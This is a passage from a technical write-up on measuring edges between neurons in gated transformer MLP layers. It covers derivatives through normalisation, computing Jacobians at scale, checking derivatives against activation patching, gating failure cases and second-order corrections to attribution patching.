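The formulas so far start from the normalised input x. An earlier neuron writes into the raw stream h, so an edge between neurons in different layers also needs the derivative of the normalisation. If S is the root mean square of h and ĥ is h scaled to length 1, that derivative is

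∂x/∂h = (1/S)(I − ĥĥᵀ)

The bracket removes any change that points along the stream, since normalisation cancels any change in the vector's length. The factor 1/S shrinks whatever remains. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) leaves the learned constants out of this step because the next weight matrix can absorb them. A researcher who does the same also has to use the weights that have absorbed the constants for w_g, w_u and c.

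Putting the pieces together, the direct derivative from an earlier neuron with write vector d to the later neuron is

(1/S)·[φ′(g)·u·w_g + φ(g)·w_u]·(I − ĥĥᵀ)d

Suppose the earlier neuron's write vector is the v of the running example, the stream has 4,096 coordinates and a root mean square of 4, and the cosine between v and the stream is 0.3. The bracket (I − ĥĥᵀ) then reduces the derivative from 0.635 to 0.620, and dividing by 4 gives 0.155. The squared edge is 0.024, about 17 times smaller than the 0.40 measured from the normalised input, and nearly all of the difference comes from S. In a wide stream, the bracket rarely matters unless the write vector is nearly parallel to the stream. It had a much larger effect on the toy neuron, whose stream has only two coordinates.

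The factor 1/S sometimes varies a lot between tokens. Sun and colleagues study massive activations, a few coordinates that exceed the typical size by several orders of magnitude on a few tokens in Llama and Qwen models. Early layers create them and late layers cancel them, so they persist through most of the stack. In a stream of 4,096 coordinates of size 1, raising one coordinate to 1,000 multiplies the root mean square by about 16. If the gate and value readings stay the same, the squared edge from an ordinary write vector becomes about 245 times smaller. These tokens will hardly affect an average over all tokens, though they are unusual in a way a researcher might want to know about.

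To get the total effect when other layers lie between the two neurons, the researcher also includes those layers' Jacobians in the product, each with its identity matrix. Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the block Jacobians of Llama 3.1 8B together and estimated how many directions still carried a change to the end. The effective number was about 436 of 4,096 for the last block alone and 6.7 for all 32 blocks. Total effects across many layers therefore pass through very few directions, which makes it hard to tell the contributions of individual early neurons apart.

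### Computing edges at scale

For a single source direction, the closed form is the cheapest method. The researcher multiplies v by W_gate and W_up once, which gives w_g·v and w_u·v for all the neurons. An ordinary run of the model supplies g and u for each prompt, and the rest is a few multiplications per neuron. Normalisation adds little. With D coordinates in the stream, the derivative of the gate reading along v is

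∂g/∂s = (w_g·v − g·(h·v)/(S·D))/S

and the value reading follows the same rule with w_u and u. On each prompt this requires only two additional numbers, S and h·v.

The closed form is inconvenient when attention or several layers lie between source and target. Automatic differentiation software can then apply the chain rule to every operation in the model, in either of two directions, without storing the full Jacobian matrix J. A Jacobian-vector product takes a direction v in the inputs and returns Jv, the response of all the outputs, so it suits one source with many targets. A vector-Jacobian product takes a weighting r of the outputs and returns rᵀJ, the sensitivity of that weighted sum to all the inputs, which suits one target with many sources.

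A program computes the full matrix with one vector-Jacobian product for each output. Jaca and colleagues did this for MLP layers in batches of tokens. Fernando and Guitchounts did it for every block of three models, on 1,000 samples of text. They passed each sample's last token by itself through an isolated copy of the block. Attention in that copy has only one token to attend to, so their Jacobians are exact for the isolated block but only approximate for the block in its usual context. Isolating an MLP alone in this way would not change its Jacobian.

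According to *A Path Already Walked*, pairwise probing takes P·|A|·|B| evaluations for P prompts, |A| sources and |B| targets. For two MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B and the 600 sentences of the agreement task, that means about 206 million pairs of neurons and 123 billion evaluations. But a single run that changes one source shows its effect on every target, so 8.6 million runs are enough. The same number of Jacobian-vector products is needed, one for each combination of source and prompt.

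For direct edges that bypass attention, the algebra allows a much larger saving. Write G = w_g·d and U = w_u·d for a source with write vector d, and hold the root mean square fixed. On each prompt the derivative is αG + βU, with α = φ′(g)u/S and β = φ(g)/S. The weights alone determine G and U, and the text affects only α and β, which belong to the target. The average squared derivative is then

G²·avg(α²) + 2GU·avg(αβ) + U²·avg(β²)

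So the prompts affect the calculation only through three averages per target neuron, however many sources there are. In the four-row table, where S is 1, these averages are 1.92, 2.90 and 6.45. With G = 0.5 and U = −0.4, they give 0.353 again. Two matrix multiplications compute G and U for all 206 million pairs, which take about 1.6 gigabytes as 32-bit numbers.

When only the total strength of a block matters, for example to compare layers, random probes can estimate it without computing the matrix. Hutchinson's estimator multiplies J by a vector v whose coordinates are +1 or −1 at random and takes the squared length of Jv. The products of different coordinates average out to zero, so the expected result is exactly the squared Frobenius norm of J. The example neuron has gradient (1.855, 0.731) along the axes w_g and w_u, so a probe returns either (1.855 + 0.731)² = 6.69 or (1.855 − 0.731)²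 = 1.26, with equal probability. The average is the correct 3.98, but each probe is off by 68 per cent.

The sampling error depends on how evenly the matrix spreads its strength over directions. If the singular values σᵢ are the factors by which J stretches its principal directions, the participation ratio

r = (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴

counts roughly how many directions matter. With k probes drawn from a normal distribution, the relative standard error is √(2/(k·r)), and probes of +1 and −1 do at least as well. When 100 directions contribute equally, two probes bring the error down to 10 per cent. When a single direction contributes everything, the same accuracy takes 200 probes. The gradient of a single neuron always belongs to the second case, so random probes are a poor way to rank neurons by sensitivity, and the three-term formula does that exactly from g and u.

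Probes are more efficient when the estimates are averaged over prompts. If each of 1,000 prompts gets a new random vector, the errors largely cancel, and the probes add at most about 4.5 per cent uncertainty to the average if the prompts have similar norms. This kind of estimate still cannot be used to identify which source affects which target.

Computing a few edges both in closed form and by automatic differentiation is a useful check, since the results should agree up to rounding. If they differ, the likely causes are a transposed matrix, a missing normalisation constant, or swapped gate and value weights.

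### How closely gate and value weights align

Whether the cross-term matters in practice depends on c. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze computed the cosine between each neuron's gate weights and value weights in 12 models from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In Llama-3.2-3B, which they present as representative, most of the absolute values are near zero, though almost every layer has outliers. In OLMo-7B, roughly 160,000 neurons write partly along a direction they read, and only about 1,100 of these, or 0.7 per cent, have a cosine above 0.5 in absolute value.

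For most neurons, then, the cross-term in the norm is small. In the running example, a cosine of 0.05 changes the squared norm by about 3 per cent. An edge should still include the interaction between the branches, because squaring the derivative along v produces another cross-term, proportional to (w_g·v)(w_u·v), which can be large even when c is exactly zero. Gerstner and Schütze describe a common pattern they call double checking, in which two nearly orthogonal reading vectors both resemble the direction of a single concept. If the reading vectors are orthogonal and the source lies halfway between them, with a cosine of 0.71 to each, then for g = 1 and u = 2 the squared derivative is 3.34, of which 1.36 comes from the interaction. Adding separate gate and value edges would miss 41 per cent of the influence of the concept that the neuron detects.

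The neurons researchers choose to study may also be less typical than the rest. Gerstner and Schütze examined six neurons from the last layers of OLMo-7B, chosen mainly because they clearly affect the predicted word. Five have cosines between 0.45 and 0.72 in absolute value. The most extreme neuron, at −0.72, has a write vector closely tied to the word "again" and tends to remove that word from the stream. With the readings of the running example, this cosine would nearly halve the squared norm, from 3.98 to 2.03.

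Alignment can also grow during training. *Scaling FP8 training to trillion-token LLMs* (Fishman, Chmiel et al., 2024) proves a result for neurons that receive large inputs: if the gate's sigmoid is flat on every training example and training has converged under a penalty on large weights, the gate and value weights must point in the same or opposite directions. With a flat sigmoid, the neuron is nearly a plain product of two readings, so the two branches become interchangeable. Most neurons in the 12 models evidently do not meet these strict conditions. But *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (Dong, Fan et al., 2026) found that the average absolute cosine in each layer rose steadily during pretraining, more strongly in a Qwen model than in one with a different attention mechanism.

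Where strong alignment does occur, its effects can be very large. In Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues traced massive activations to a few neurons with nearly parallel gate and value weights and unusually large write weights. On the affected tokens, SiLU returns almost exactly its input, so such a neuron approximately squares a single reading. If that reading is 10 and the weights have length 1, the squared norm of the gradient is about 400, and half of it is the cross-term. Since the edge is an average of squares, a few such neurons can account for much of a layer's total. Computing c for every neuron takes very little compute, so there is no need to assume it is small.

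### How sensitive whole layers are

Jaca and colleagues measured the MLP Jacobian in every layer of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a SwiGLU model with 28 layers and a stream of 1,536 coordinates. They repeated the analysis on Phi-4-mini-instruct, which has 3.8 billion parameters, and got qualitatively identical results. They summarised each layer by its spectral norm and its isotropic expansion. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the layer stretches a small change in any direction. The isotropic expansion is ‖J‖²/D, the average squared stretch of a change in a random direction, so an expansion of 4 corresponds to a typical stretch of 2.

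The spectral norm was above 1 in every layer, and the expansion was above 1 in all but the first few. The measured stretching increased towards the end of the network. The Jacobians are taken with respect to the normalised input, and normalisation first shrinks a change in the residual stream by the factor S, so each MLP amplifies changes in the stream by less than these amounts. Jaca and colleagues treat normalisation as a separate step that counteracts the expansion in the MLP and attention layers.

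They also derive an approximation for the expansion that does not require any Jacobian. With N neurons in the layer and averages taken over the neurons, it amounts to

‖J‖²/D ≈ ‖W_down‖²/(D·N) · [‖W_gate‖²·avg(φ′(g)²u²) + ‖W_up‖²·avg(φ(g)²)]

This is the squared norm of a single neuron's gradient, summed over the layer, with three simplifications. It leaves out the cross-term between gate and value, which should be small because most reading vectors are nearly orthogonal. It ignores interactions between different neurons because they have mixed signs and should largely cancel. And it replaces each neuron's weight norms with the layer's averages, which physicists call a mean-field approximation. The formula uses the norms of three weight matrices and two averages from an ordinary run of the model.

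The formula tracked the measured expansion across all layers. Jaca and colleagues directly tested the assumptions about interactions and weight norms and found that both held reasonably well, with the largest deviations in the last few layers. The main gap between formula and measurement was in the second and third layers, where a few outlier tokens inflated the average. This location is consistent with massive activations, which first appear in the MLP of the second layer in Llama 2 7B, though Jaca and colleagues do not make this link.

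Because the formula predicts a layer's total well, it can be used to check a computation. A measured total far from the prediction points to a bug or to unusual neurons. The formula's success also limits what we can learn from a layer's total, because the formula doesn't use the directions the neurons read or write. Two layers with completely different edges could therefore have the same expansion. A layer can also stretch some directions far more than others. Fernando and Guitchounts found that in the first five blocks of Llama 3.1 8B, the most stretched direction changed about a million times as much as the least stretched one. In the next 15 blocks, the ratio was between 100 and 1,000.

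Jaca and colleagues also tested how actual perturbations spread through complete layers. In the middle of the network, the resulting change grew in proportion to the perturbation, with a fitted exponent of 0.993 ± 0.007 (exact proportionality would give 1), so derivatives are accurate for perturbations of this size. The relationship broke down for the smallest perturbations because the model ran in 16-bit arithmetic, and rounding errors of about 0.0005 masked the effect. The perturbations in their main experiments had a total length of only 0.00025 to 0.0005, whereas patching replaces an activation outright.

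## Checking the derivative by perturbing activations

Most questions about a model concern changes of ordinary size, such as turning a subject from singular to plural. To check whether the effect of such a change can be predicted from the derivative, a researcher has to make the change on a sample of edges and compare the measured effects with the predictions.

### The procedure

1. Run the model on a prompt and store its activations.
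2. Change the source by a stated amount t. For a direction, add t times the direction to the residual stream. For a neuron, add t to its activation.
3. Recompute the quantities that the definition of the edge allows to respond, and hold the others at their stored values.
4. Read the target and subtract its stored value. This difference is the finite effect, to compare with t times the derivative.
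5. Repeat with larger, smaller and negative values of t, and on other prompts.

The neuron from the previous section has g = 1 and u = 2, and each unit of the source direction adds 0.5 to the gate reading and subtracts 0.4 from the value reading. With the steps applied to the normalised input, the comparison looks like this:

| Step | Derivative predicts | True change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.062 |
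| 0.5 | 0.318 | 0.287 |
| 1 | 0.635 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1.27 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 2.54 | −0.32 |
| −1 | −0.635 | −0.715 |

The derivative is accurate to about 2 per cent for a step of 0.1, but for a step of 2 it predicts almost twice the true change. For a step of 4 it gets the sign wrong, because the source has opened the gate to g = 3 but cut the value reading to 0.4, so the larger gate multiplies a small value.

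The relevant row depends on how much the source varies in practice. In the agreement example, one unit of the source is the average difference between plural and singular sentences, so a step of 1 is the natural test. For a source without such a unit, a reasonable step is its standard deviation over the prompts. Small steps in both directions are useful for finding mistakes in the code. The average of the slopes for steps of +0.1 and −0.1 is 0.6350, and the exact derivative is 0.6352. A larger gap at that step size would suggest a bug.

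The comparison should be made separately for each prompt, because an overestimate on one prompt can cancel an underestimate on another. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) takes the absolute difference on each input before averaging for the same reason. A control also helps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends patching unrelated states and testing on held-out families of prompts. For a single edge, the equivalent control is a step of the same length in a random direction.

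When the target is the model's answer rather than a neuron, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer to measure the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers, which are the scores the model converts into probabilities. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started, so measuring probability would add another nonlinearity to the one being tested. However, a patch that damages the model can increase the logit difference by lowering the wrong answer's logit, which looks like an improvement, so it is worth checking the two logits separately.

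### Holding the other paths fixed

Changing an activation and letting the rest of the model run gives the total effect of the change. Path patching, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalised from earlier work on attention heads, isolates a direct effect by giving each path its own copy of the input.

Take a network of two layers, f₀ and f₁, that both add to the stream. Its output is

f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

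The input x appears four times, once for each path to the output. Replacing x with its value from another prompt only in the f₀ nested inside f₁ changes the path through both layers and leaves the other three unchanged. To test a direct edge between two neurons, the researcher changes the earlier neuron's contribution only in the copy of the stream that the later neuron reads.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements of components A, B and C that give the same results under ordinary patching. In the first, A affects C only through B. In the second, A affects C directly, while B reads A and boosts or dampens the effect. Path patching shows a direct connection from A to C only in the second.

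For a direct edge into a gated neuron there is a shortcut, since the activation depends on the stream only through g and u. Suppose the source adds t times the write vector d to a stream h with D coordinates and root mean square S. The new readings are

g′ = (S·g + t·w_g·d)/S′ and u′ = (S·u + t·w_u·d)/S′, where S′² = S² + (2t·h·d + t²‖d‖²)/D

and the finite effect is φ(g′)u′ − φ(g)u. No further run of the model is necessary. In the example with S = 4, D = 4,096 and a cosine of 0.3 between write vector and stream, a step of 1 in the normalised input corresponds to a step of 4 in the stream. The exact effect of that step is 0.479, compared with 0.500 when S stays fixed.

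A graphics processor can handle the calculation even for all the pairs of neurons and sentences in the earlier Llama 3.1 8B example. The derivative still takes much less computation, but there is little reason to leave direct edges unchecked. Edges that pass through attention or other MLP layers require new runs, so a researcher will usually be able to check only a sample of them.

### What to change the activation to

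A step along a direction adds to the stored value, while the other common methods replace it. Heimersheim and Nanda compare most of these replacement methods in their guide.

| Kind of change | New value of the source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Small step | The stored value plus a small amount | Uninformative about large changes |
| Noise | Its value when the token embeddings contain random noise | Results depend on the noise level |
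| Zeroing | Zero | Zero may be far from any usual value |
| Mean replacement | Its average over a dataset | The average may itself be unusual |
| Another prompt | Its value on a matched prompt | Tests only what differs between the prompts |

In most situations, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend replacing an activation with its value from another prompt. Between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", only the landmark changes, whereas zeroing an activation also removes any information it carried about the language of the sentence or the kind of fact in question. The weakness in the last row comes from this same precision. Swapping "Angela Merkel" for "Joe Biden" in a sentence about which country someone leads will not reveal components that respond to political leaders in general, because both prompts contain one.

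Adding noise avoids the need for a second prompt, but the noise is hard to calibrate. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compares adding noise of three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings with replacing tokens to form another ordinary prompt, and finds that results are sensitive to such choices. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the model can still recover the right answer if the noise is slightly weaker than in the original experiments.

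Mean replacement can behave oddly in a gated layer because it can set the gate reading to a value that never occurs. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) distinguishes it from resampling, which draws values from many other prompts and averages the effects. Suppose a neuron has g = 2 and u = 3, and on other prompts its gate reading is −2 half the time and 2 the other half. Replacing the gate reading with its mean of 0, which it never takes, lowers the activation from 5.28 to 0. Resampling leaves the activation at 5.28 half the time and lowers it to −0.72 otherwise, so the average effect is −3.00.

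Whole vectors have the same problem. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, trained a sparse autoencoder on single-token activations from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Its squared error was 16 per cent of the signal on single tokens and 36 per cent on activations averaged over a turn of conversation. They conclude that such averages lie well outside the autoencoder's training distribution.

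### States the model never visits

The larger the change, the more likely it is to put the network in a state that no text would produce. The calculation is then still correct, but it is poor evidence of how the network works in use. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, warns that patching can create such states and that zeroing is especially likely to. Zeroing the output of a whole layer is a large change, but zeroing a single neuron in a gated layer is often a modest one, because many of these neurons' activations are already close to zero, as the experiment with skipped neurons in Qwen and Llama models suggested.

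In a gated neuron, the combination of readings can be unusual even when each reading is ordinary. If a neuron's gate and value branches both detect the same concept, g and u rise and fall together on real text, so a patch that raises g and leaves u low produces a pair that never occurs there. To check for this, a researcher can record (g, u) for the target on a few thousand tokens of ordinary text and see whether the perturbed pair falls among them. Passing this test does not guarantee that the rest of the stream is normal, but failing it is a good reason to discount the result.

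### Steps lost to rounding

Very small steps avoid unusual states, but rounding can distort or hide their effect. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values near 1.5 are about 0.008 apart. The example neuron's activation is 1.462. A step of 0.005 should raise it by 0.0032, but rounding the activation to bfloat16 turns this into 0.0078, giving an estimated derivative of 1.56 instead of 0.635. A step of 0.001 produces no change after rounding.

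Rounding in the residual stream can erase much larger steps. A step of length 0.5, spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates, adds about 0.008 to each. Between 4 and 8, bfloat16 values are 0.031 apart, so every coordinate in that range rounds back to its original value. A researcher who saw no effect might conclude that the edge was absent.

The simplest remedy is to run the check in 32-bit arithmetic, where adjacent values near 1.5 are about 0.0000001 apart. Subtracting two nearly equal numbers can still lose precision when the numbers come from long sums. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) used 64-bit arithmetic for this reason when comparing a model's loss with and without a change to one layer. If only bfloat16 is available, the step should be large enough to move the target by many times the spacing between bfloat16 values.

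### When a near-zero derivative hides a strong effect

The errors in the running example grow gradually, and testing a few step sizes reveals them. A gate can also make the derivative nearly zero where a realistic change in the activation would have a large effect. This second error is worse for a map of edges, because ranking by squared derivative puts the edge at the bottom of the list, where a researcher is unlikely to look.

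The table shows three cases with a single source. The full step is one unit of the source in the cancelling-branches case. It raises both readings by 2 in the silent-neuron case and raises the gate reading by 8 in the closed-gate case.

| | Derivative predicts, full step | True change, 10% of step | 50% of step | Full step | Full step reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling branches (g = 1, u = 2) | 0 | −0.005 | −0.14 | −0.57 | −0.44 |
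| Silent neuron (g = 0, u = 0) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 3.52 | 0.48 |
| Closed gate (g = −6, u = 3) | −0.30 | −0.04 | −0.67 | 5.33 | 0.04 |

**Cancelling branches.** Suppose w_g·v is 0.5 as before, but w_u·v is −1.269, which requires w_u to have a norm greater than 1. The gate branch contributes +0.928 to the derivative and the value branch contributes −0.928, so the derivative is zero. A unit step along v changes g to 1.5 and u to 0.731, and the activation falls from 1.46 to 0.90. The activation also falls when the source moves the other way, because it is at a local maximum along v.

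This cancellation can be detected because the effect has the same sign for positive and negative steps and grows roughly with the square of the step, while the two branch contributions are both large. The closed form already provides these contributions without extra computation, so it makes sense to store them separately. Varied prompts also help, because the contributions cancel exactly only for particular readings. For example, if u is 3 instead of 2, the derivative is 0.46.

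Large contributions can cancel in ungated networks too. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) examines a neuron in a small handwritten-digit classifier that was highly active on images of a 3 but contributed little to the score for "3". Its influence split into 16,384 paths, whose large positive and negative contributions nearly cancelled. Most of this cancellation was hidden in the net effects of the next layer's neurons, so how much a researcher sees depends on the level at which they add up contributions.

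When a neuron's readings g and u are both 0, the derivative of its activation is zero in every direction, because the gate term is multiplied by u and the value term by φ(0), which is also 0. Yet raising both readings by 2 raises the activation to 3.52. The derivative also underestimates the change when the readings are merely close to zero. At g = u = 0.1, it predicts a change of 0.21 for the same step, but the true change is 3.92.

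A silent neuron has an activation and a whole-gradient norm that are both close to zero, which distinguishes it from a neuron with cancelling branches. Zeroing a silent neuron will not reveal its influence, because its activation is already close to zero. Larger steps or prompts on which the neuron is active will reveal it.

When the gate is closed, as at g = −6 and u = 3, small changes in g barely affect the activation. The slope of SiLU is slightly negative there, so the derivative predicts that raising g by 8 will lower the activation by 0.30. The activation actually rises by 5.33. Small steps don't expose this error because they stay on the flat part of the curve, where the effect is small, negative and close to the prediction. The effect turns positive only when g passes zero, then rises steeply. Across prompts, the error typically shows up as mostly tiny effects with a few very large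 ones.

This failure matters if the source neuron can open the gate. With w_g·d = 0.5 and a stream with a root mean square of 4, the neuron's activation must change by 64 to raise g by 8. If it never varies that much, the edge is negligible in practice, as the derivative indicates. Switching from one prompt to another changes many sources at once, and together they can open a gate that no single neuron could.

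### Two edges that work only together

The fourth failure involves two sources, one feeding the gate branch and the other the value branch. With g = u = 0 again, raising only g to 2 changes nothing because u is still 0, and raising only u to 2 changes nothing because φ(0) is 0. Raising both to 2 gives 3.52. Perturbing either source alone has exactly zero effect, whatever the size of the perturbation, so the procedure above and the derivative both miss this case.

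Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the problem with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination. If a researcher starts from a prompt of random words and restores one component at a time, only restoring the neuron brings back "Prize". The head's output and the word "Peace" each appear to do nothing. Starting from "Nobel Peace" and corrupting one component at a time shows that all three matter.

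The same reversal works for the gated neuron. On a text where g = u = 2, removing either source takes the activation from 3.52 to 0, and the derivatives are also large, at 2.18 for the gate reading and 1.76 for the value reading. The prompts should therefore include some that activate the target. Removal can also miss effects when either of two components is sufficient alone, because one can compensate for the loss of the other. Testing in both directions addresses both problems.

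Even so, the separate effects do not add up. Removing each source from the active neuron changes it by −3.52, for a sum of −7.05, while removing both together also changes it by −3.52. For a source that moves only g and another that moves only u, the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects by exactly

[φ(g + Δg) − φ(g)]·Δu

The interaction is zero only if the gate's output or the value reading does not change, so a nonzero interaction is normal in a gated layer. In the running example, raising g by 1 adds 2.06 to the activation and raising u by 1 adds 0.73. Raising both by 1 adds 3.82, which is 1.03 more than the sum of the separate changes.

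In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) prove a general version for any two edges that enter the same component. For small changes, the interaction is approximately the product of the two changes, weighted by the second derivatives of the outcome. They conclude that scoring each edge independently cannot always capture how much a path matters. For the gated neuron at zero, their approximation gives φ′(0)·2·2 = 2 instead of 3.52, so it shows that there is an interaction but underestimates its size for a change this large.

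Tan and colleagues also trained a graph neural network to identify the edges of known circuits in partly synthetic transformers. On 16 held-out cases, its median score for ranking true edges above false ones was 0.946, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they stopped the network from combining information between connected edges, the score fell to 0.926. The gain from combining information is modest, and Tan and colleagues do not attribute it to interactions alone.

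Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied induction, in which a model repeats a sequence from earlier in the text, in an ordinarily trained transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. An induction head has three inputs: the query, key and value. When they restricted one input at a time to the paths that a simple theory considers important, 36, 51 or 47 per cent of the behaviour was left unexplained, depending on the input. Restricting all three left 72 per cent unexplained, far less than the sum of 134. This would be expected if the head needs all three inputs, because damaging a second input matters less once the first has failed. Errors of opposite sign may also have cancelled.

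Testing every pair of sources takes a lot of compute, since 1,000 sources form 499,500 pairs for each target. The weights of a gated layer can narrow the search, because a strong conjunction requires one source that moves the gate reading and another that moves the value reading. Pairing the 50 sources that have the largest |w_g·d| with the 50 that have the largest |w_u·d| leaves at most 2,500 pairs. For direct edges, the exact formula gives the joint effects of these pairs without further runs.

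### How often local estimates hold

The constructed failures show what can go wrong but not how often. The most detailed measurement comes from Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the input of an MLP layer and another on its output, with a penalty on the absolute size of the derivatives between the two sets of features. They wanted to describe the layer so that each output feature depends on few input features. Each autoencoder keeps only its 32 strongest features per token, so the Jacobian has at most 1,024 non-zero entries per token, which made training practical.

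To test the derivatives, Farnik and colleagues lowered an input feature by 1 and recorded the change in an output feature. This was a substantial step, since the median value of an active input feature was 2.5. In a layer of Pythia-410m, the size of the derivative nearly matched the size of the change for 97.7 per cent of 10 million pairs. In a sample of 10,000 pairs, 88 per cent of the relationships were linear, and another 10 per cent were flat up to a threshold and linear above it. The remaining 2 per cent fitted neither description, though most were still close to linear.

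In the smaller Pythia-70m, the errors included a cluster of pairs, 2.1 per cent of the total, with a derivative near zero but a large actual change. Most of these pairs started close to a threshold, and the step carried them across it. They resemble the closed gate, except that the step usually switched an output feature off. With 1,024 pairs per token, an error rate of 2.3 per cent means about 24 errors per token, and a ranking by derivative would place many of those pairs last.

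The high success rate also partly reflects the experiment's design. The test covered only features that were already active, so it could not detect an inactive feature that a larger input would switch on. The training penalty pushed most derivatives towards zero, and pairs with a zero derivative and no effect presumably count as matches. The penalty also made the relationships more linear than they were with ordinary autoencoders. The 97.7 per cent therefore applies to this particular pair of dictionaries, and the rate might be lower if the same layer were described by its neurons.

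As a control, Farnik and colleagues repeated the training on a transformer with random weights. The Jacobians were much sparser in the trained model, which suggests that the sparsity reflects something the model learned. However, this control measures how many derivatives are large, not how accurate they are, and a random MLP could be just as close to linear as the trained one.

The main obstacle to applying the result here is that Pythia's MLPs have no gate. Farnik and colleagues left gated layers to future work and expected the extension to be fairly easy. The closed form shows that the Jacobian is fairly easy to compute for gated layers, but it doesn't show how accurately the Jacobian predicts the effect of a finite step. An ungated GELU neuron is almost perfectly linear once its input is well above zero. A gated neuron is still approximately the product g·u when g is well above zero,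 so a source that changes both g and u adds a term that grows with the square of the step. For the example neuron at g = 5 and u = 2, the derivative predicts a change of −0.96 for a unit step, and the true change is −1.17. These terms may have mixed signs and largely cancel across a whole layer, but that would have to be measured.

Balogh tested linearity differently, by replacing entire MLP layers with the linear map that best fitted their outputs on 10,000 tokens. In GPT-2 Large, replacing one layer raised perplexity by between 0.38 and 3.7 per cent, depending on the layer. In Pythia-2.8B, the increase ranged from 1.9 per cent for a middle layer to 513 per cent for the first. The replacement barely changed the loss on most tokens. In a middle layer of GPT-2 Medium, the median increase in loss was 0.003, but for one token in 20 it was 0.45 or more.

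Knowing the token was not enough to predict where the linear map would fail. Balogh listed 221 tokens that seemed to need the full MLP in one set of Wikipedia articles. Of the 149 that could be checked in other articles, only 47 still seemed to need it. This is a reason to check derivatives on a varied sample of contexts rather than exclude a fixed list of difficult tokens.

Balogh's test is stricter than a check on derivatives in that a single linear map has to work for every text, while a derivative can differ from one text to the next. It is more lenient in that replacing a layer that adds little to the residual stream has little effect even when the layer is highly nonlinear, as Balogh acknowledges. The models were again ungated. Balogh cites the good performance of gated layers without φ as a sign that the nonlinearity matters little, but a gated neuron without φ still computes g·u,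 which is not linear, so its derivatives still change with the input.

Der and colleagues tested edges between features at four depths of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a gated model. They added a vector of length 1 along a source feature's direction at every token of a conversational turn and measured the change in a target feature. They made 36,000 interventions, covering the 40 strongest edges for each of three kinds of autoencoder in each of 300 conversations. The sign of the edge matched the sign of the effect in nearly 100 per cent of cases overall, and in at least 95 per cent for every conversation.

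Edge strengths also correlated substantially with the sizes of the effects, though less so in longer conversations, where Der and colleagues suggest that higher-order effects accumulate. Part of the mismatch arises because their edge strength multiplies the gradient by the source feature's activation, whereas every intervention had the same length, so even a perfectly linear model would not have produced a correlation of 1.

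These results support using derivatives to find the direction of strong edges in a gated model, at least for modest steps. A vector of length 1 is probably a small change in a stream of 3,584 coordinates, which has a length of about 60 if its coordinates are around 1 in size. The edges also run through attention and several layers, so the test does not isolate the MLP. Der and colleagues selected the 40 strongest edges, which excludes the weak ones, where all four gating failures would occur.

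A check on a gated layer should therefore include some edges from the top of the ranking, some chosen at random, and some with a small derivative but a large w_g·d or w_u·d. The derivative is most likely to miss an effect in the last group. If the finite effects in that group often exceed the predictions, the researcher can use the finite effects as edge strengths instead. *A Path Already Walked* proposes this for its first experiment, with attention heads as the nodes and patching effects on held-out prompts as the edges.

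## Correcting the estimate or choosing another linear rule

If the finite effects in a sample disagree with the derivative, a researcher can improve the estimate or use a different linear rule. An improved estimate still estimates the effect of a stated change, whereas most of the other rules divide a neuron's existing activation among its inputs. The share assigned to an input can differ from the effect of changing it, even in sign.

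No estimate is necessary for a direct edge into a gated neuron, because the new gate and value readings give the finite effect exactly. Corrections are useful for edges that pass through attention or other MLP layers, and for effects on the model's final answer. The examples below still use a single neuron because its true response is easy to calculate.

### Attribution patching and its error

Patching every component of a model separately takes one forward pass (an ordinary run of the model) per component. Neel Nanda proposed attribution patching as a substitute that needs less compute because it estimates all the effects together. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, records the activations, and computes the gradient of a target quantity M on the first prompt with one backward pass. If a component's activation changes by δ between the prompts, its estimated effect is ∇M·δ.

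M is usually the difference between two logits, but it can also be a neuron's activation. The estimate is then the derivative along the edge times the step. In the running example, the neuron has g = 1 and u = 2, and the source adds 0.5 to g and subtracts 0.4 from u. The estimate is 0.635 and the true change is 0.500.

The largest part of such an error is usually a term that the researcher can calculate:

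true effect = ∇M·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of M. For a single gated neuron whose readings change by Δg and Δu, the second-order term is

½φ″(g)·u·(Δg)² + φ′(g)·Δg·Δu

The first part comes from the bend in φ, and ungated neurons have a similar part. The second exists only because the neuron multiplies two readings. In the running example the two parts are 0.076 and −0.186, and adding them lowers the estimate to 0.525. The improvement is larger after squaring. The derivative gives a squared edge of 0.40, the corrected estimate gives 0.28, and the true value is 0.25.

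The table applies the correction to this example and to three of the failures from the previous section.

| | Derivative | With second-order term | Five gradients along the path | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.635 | 0.525 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Cancelling branches | 0 | −0.51 | −0.57 | −0.57 |
| Silent neuron | 0 | 2.00 | 3.51 | 3.52 |
| Closed gate | −0.30 | −1.24 | 5.31 | 5.33 |

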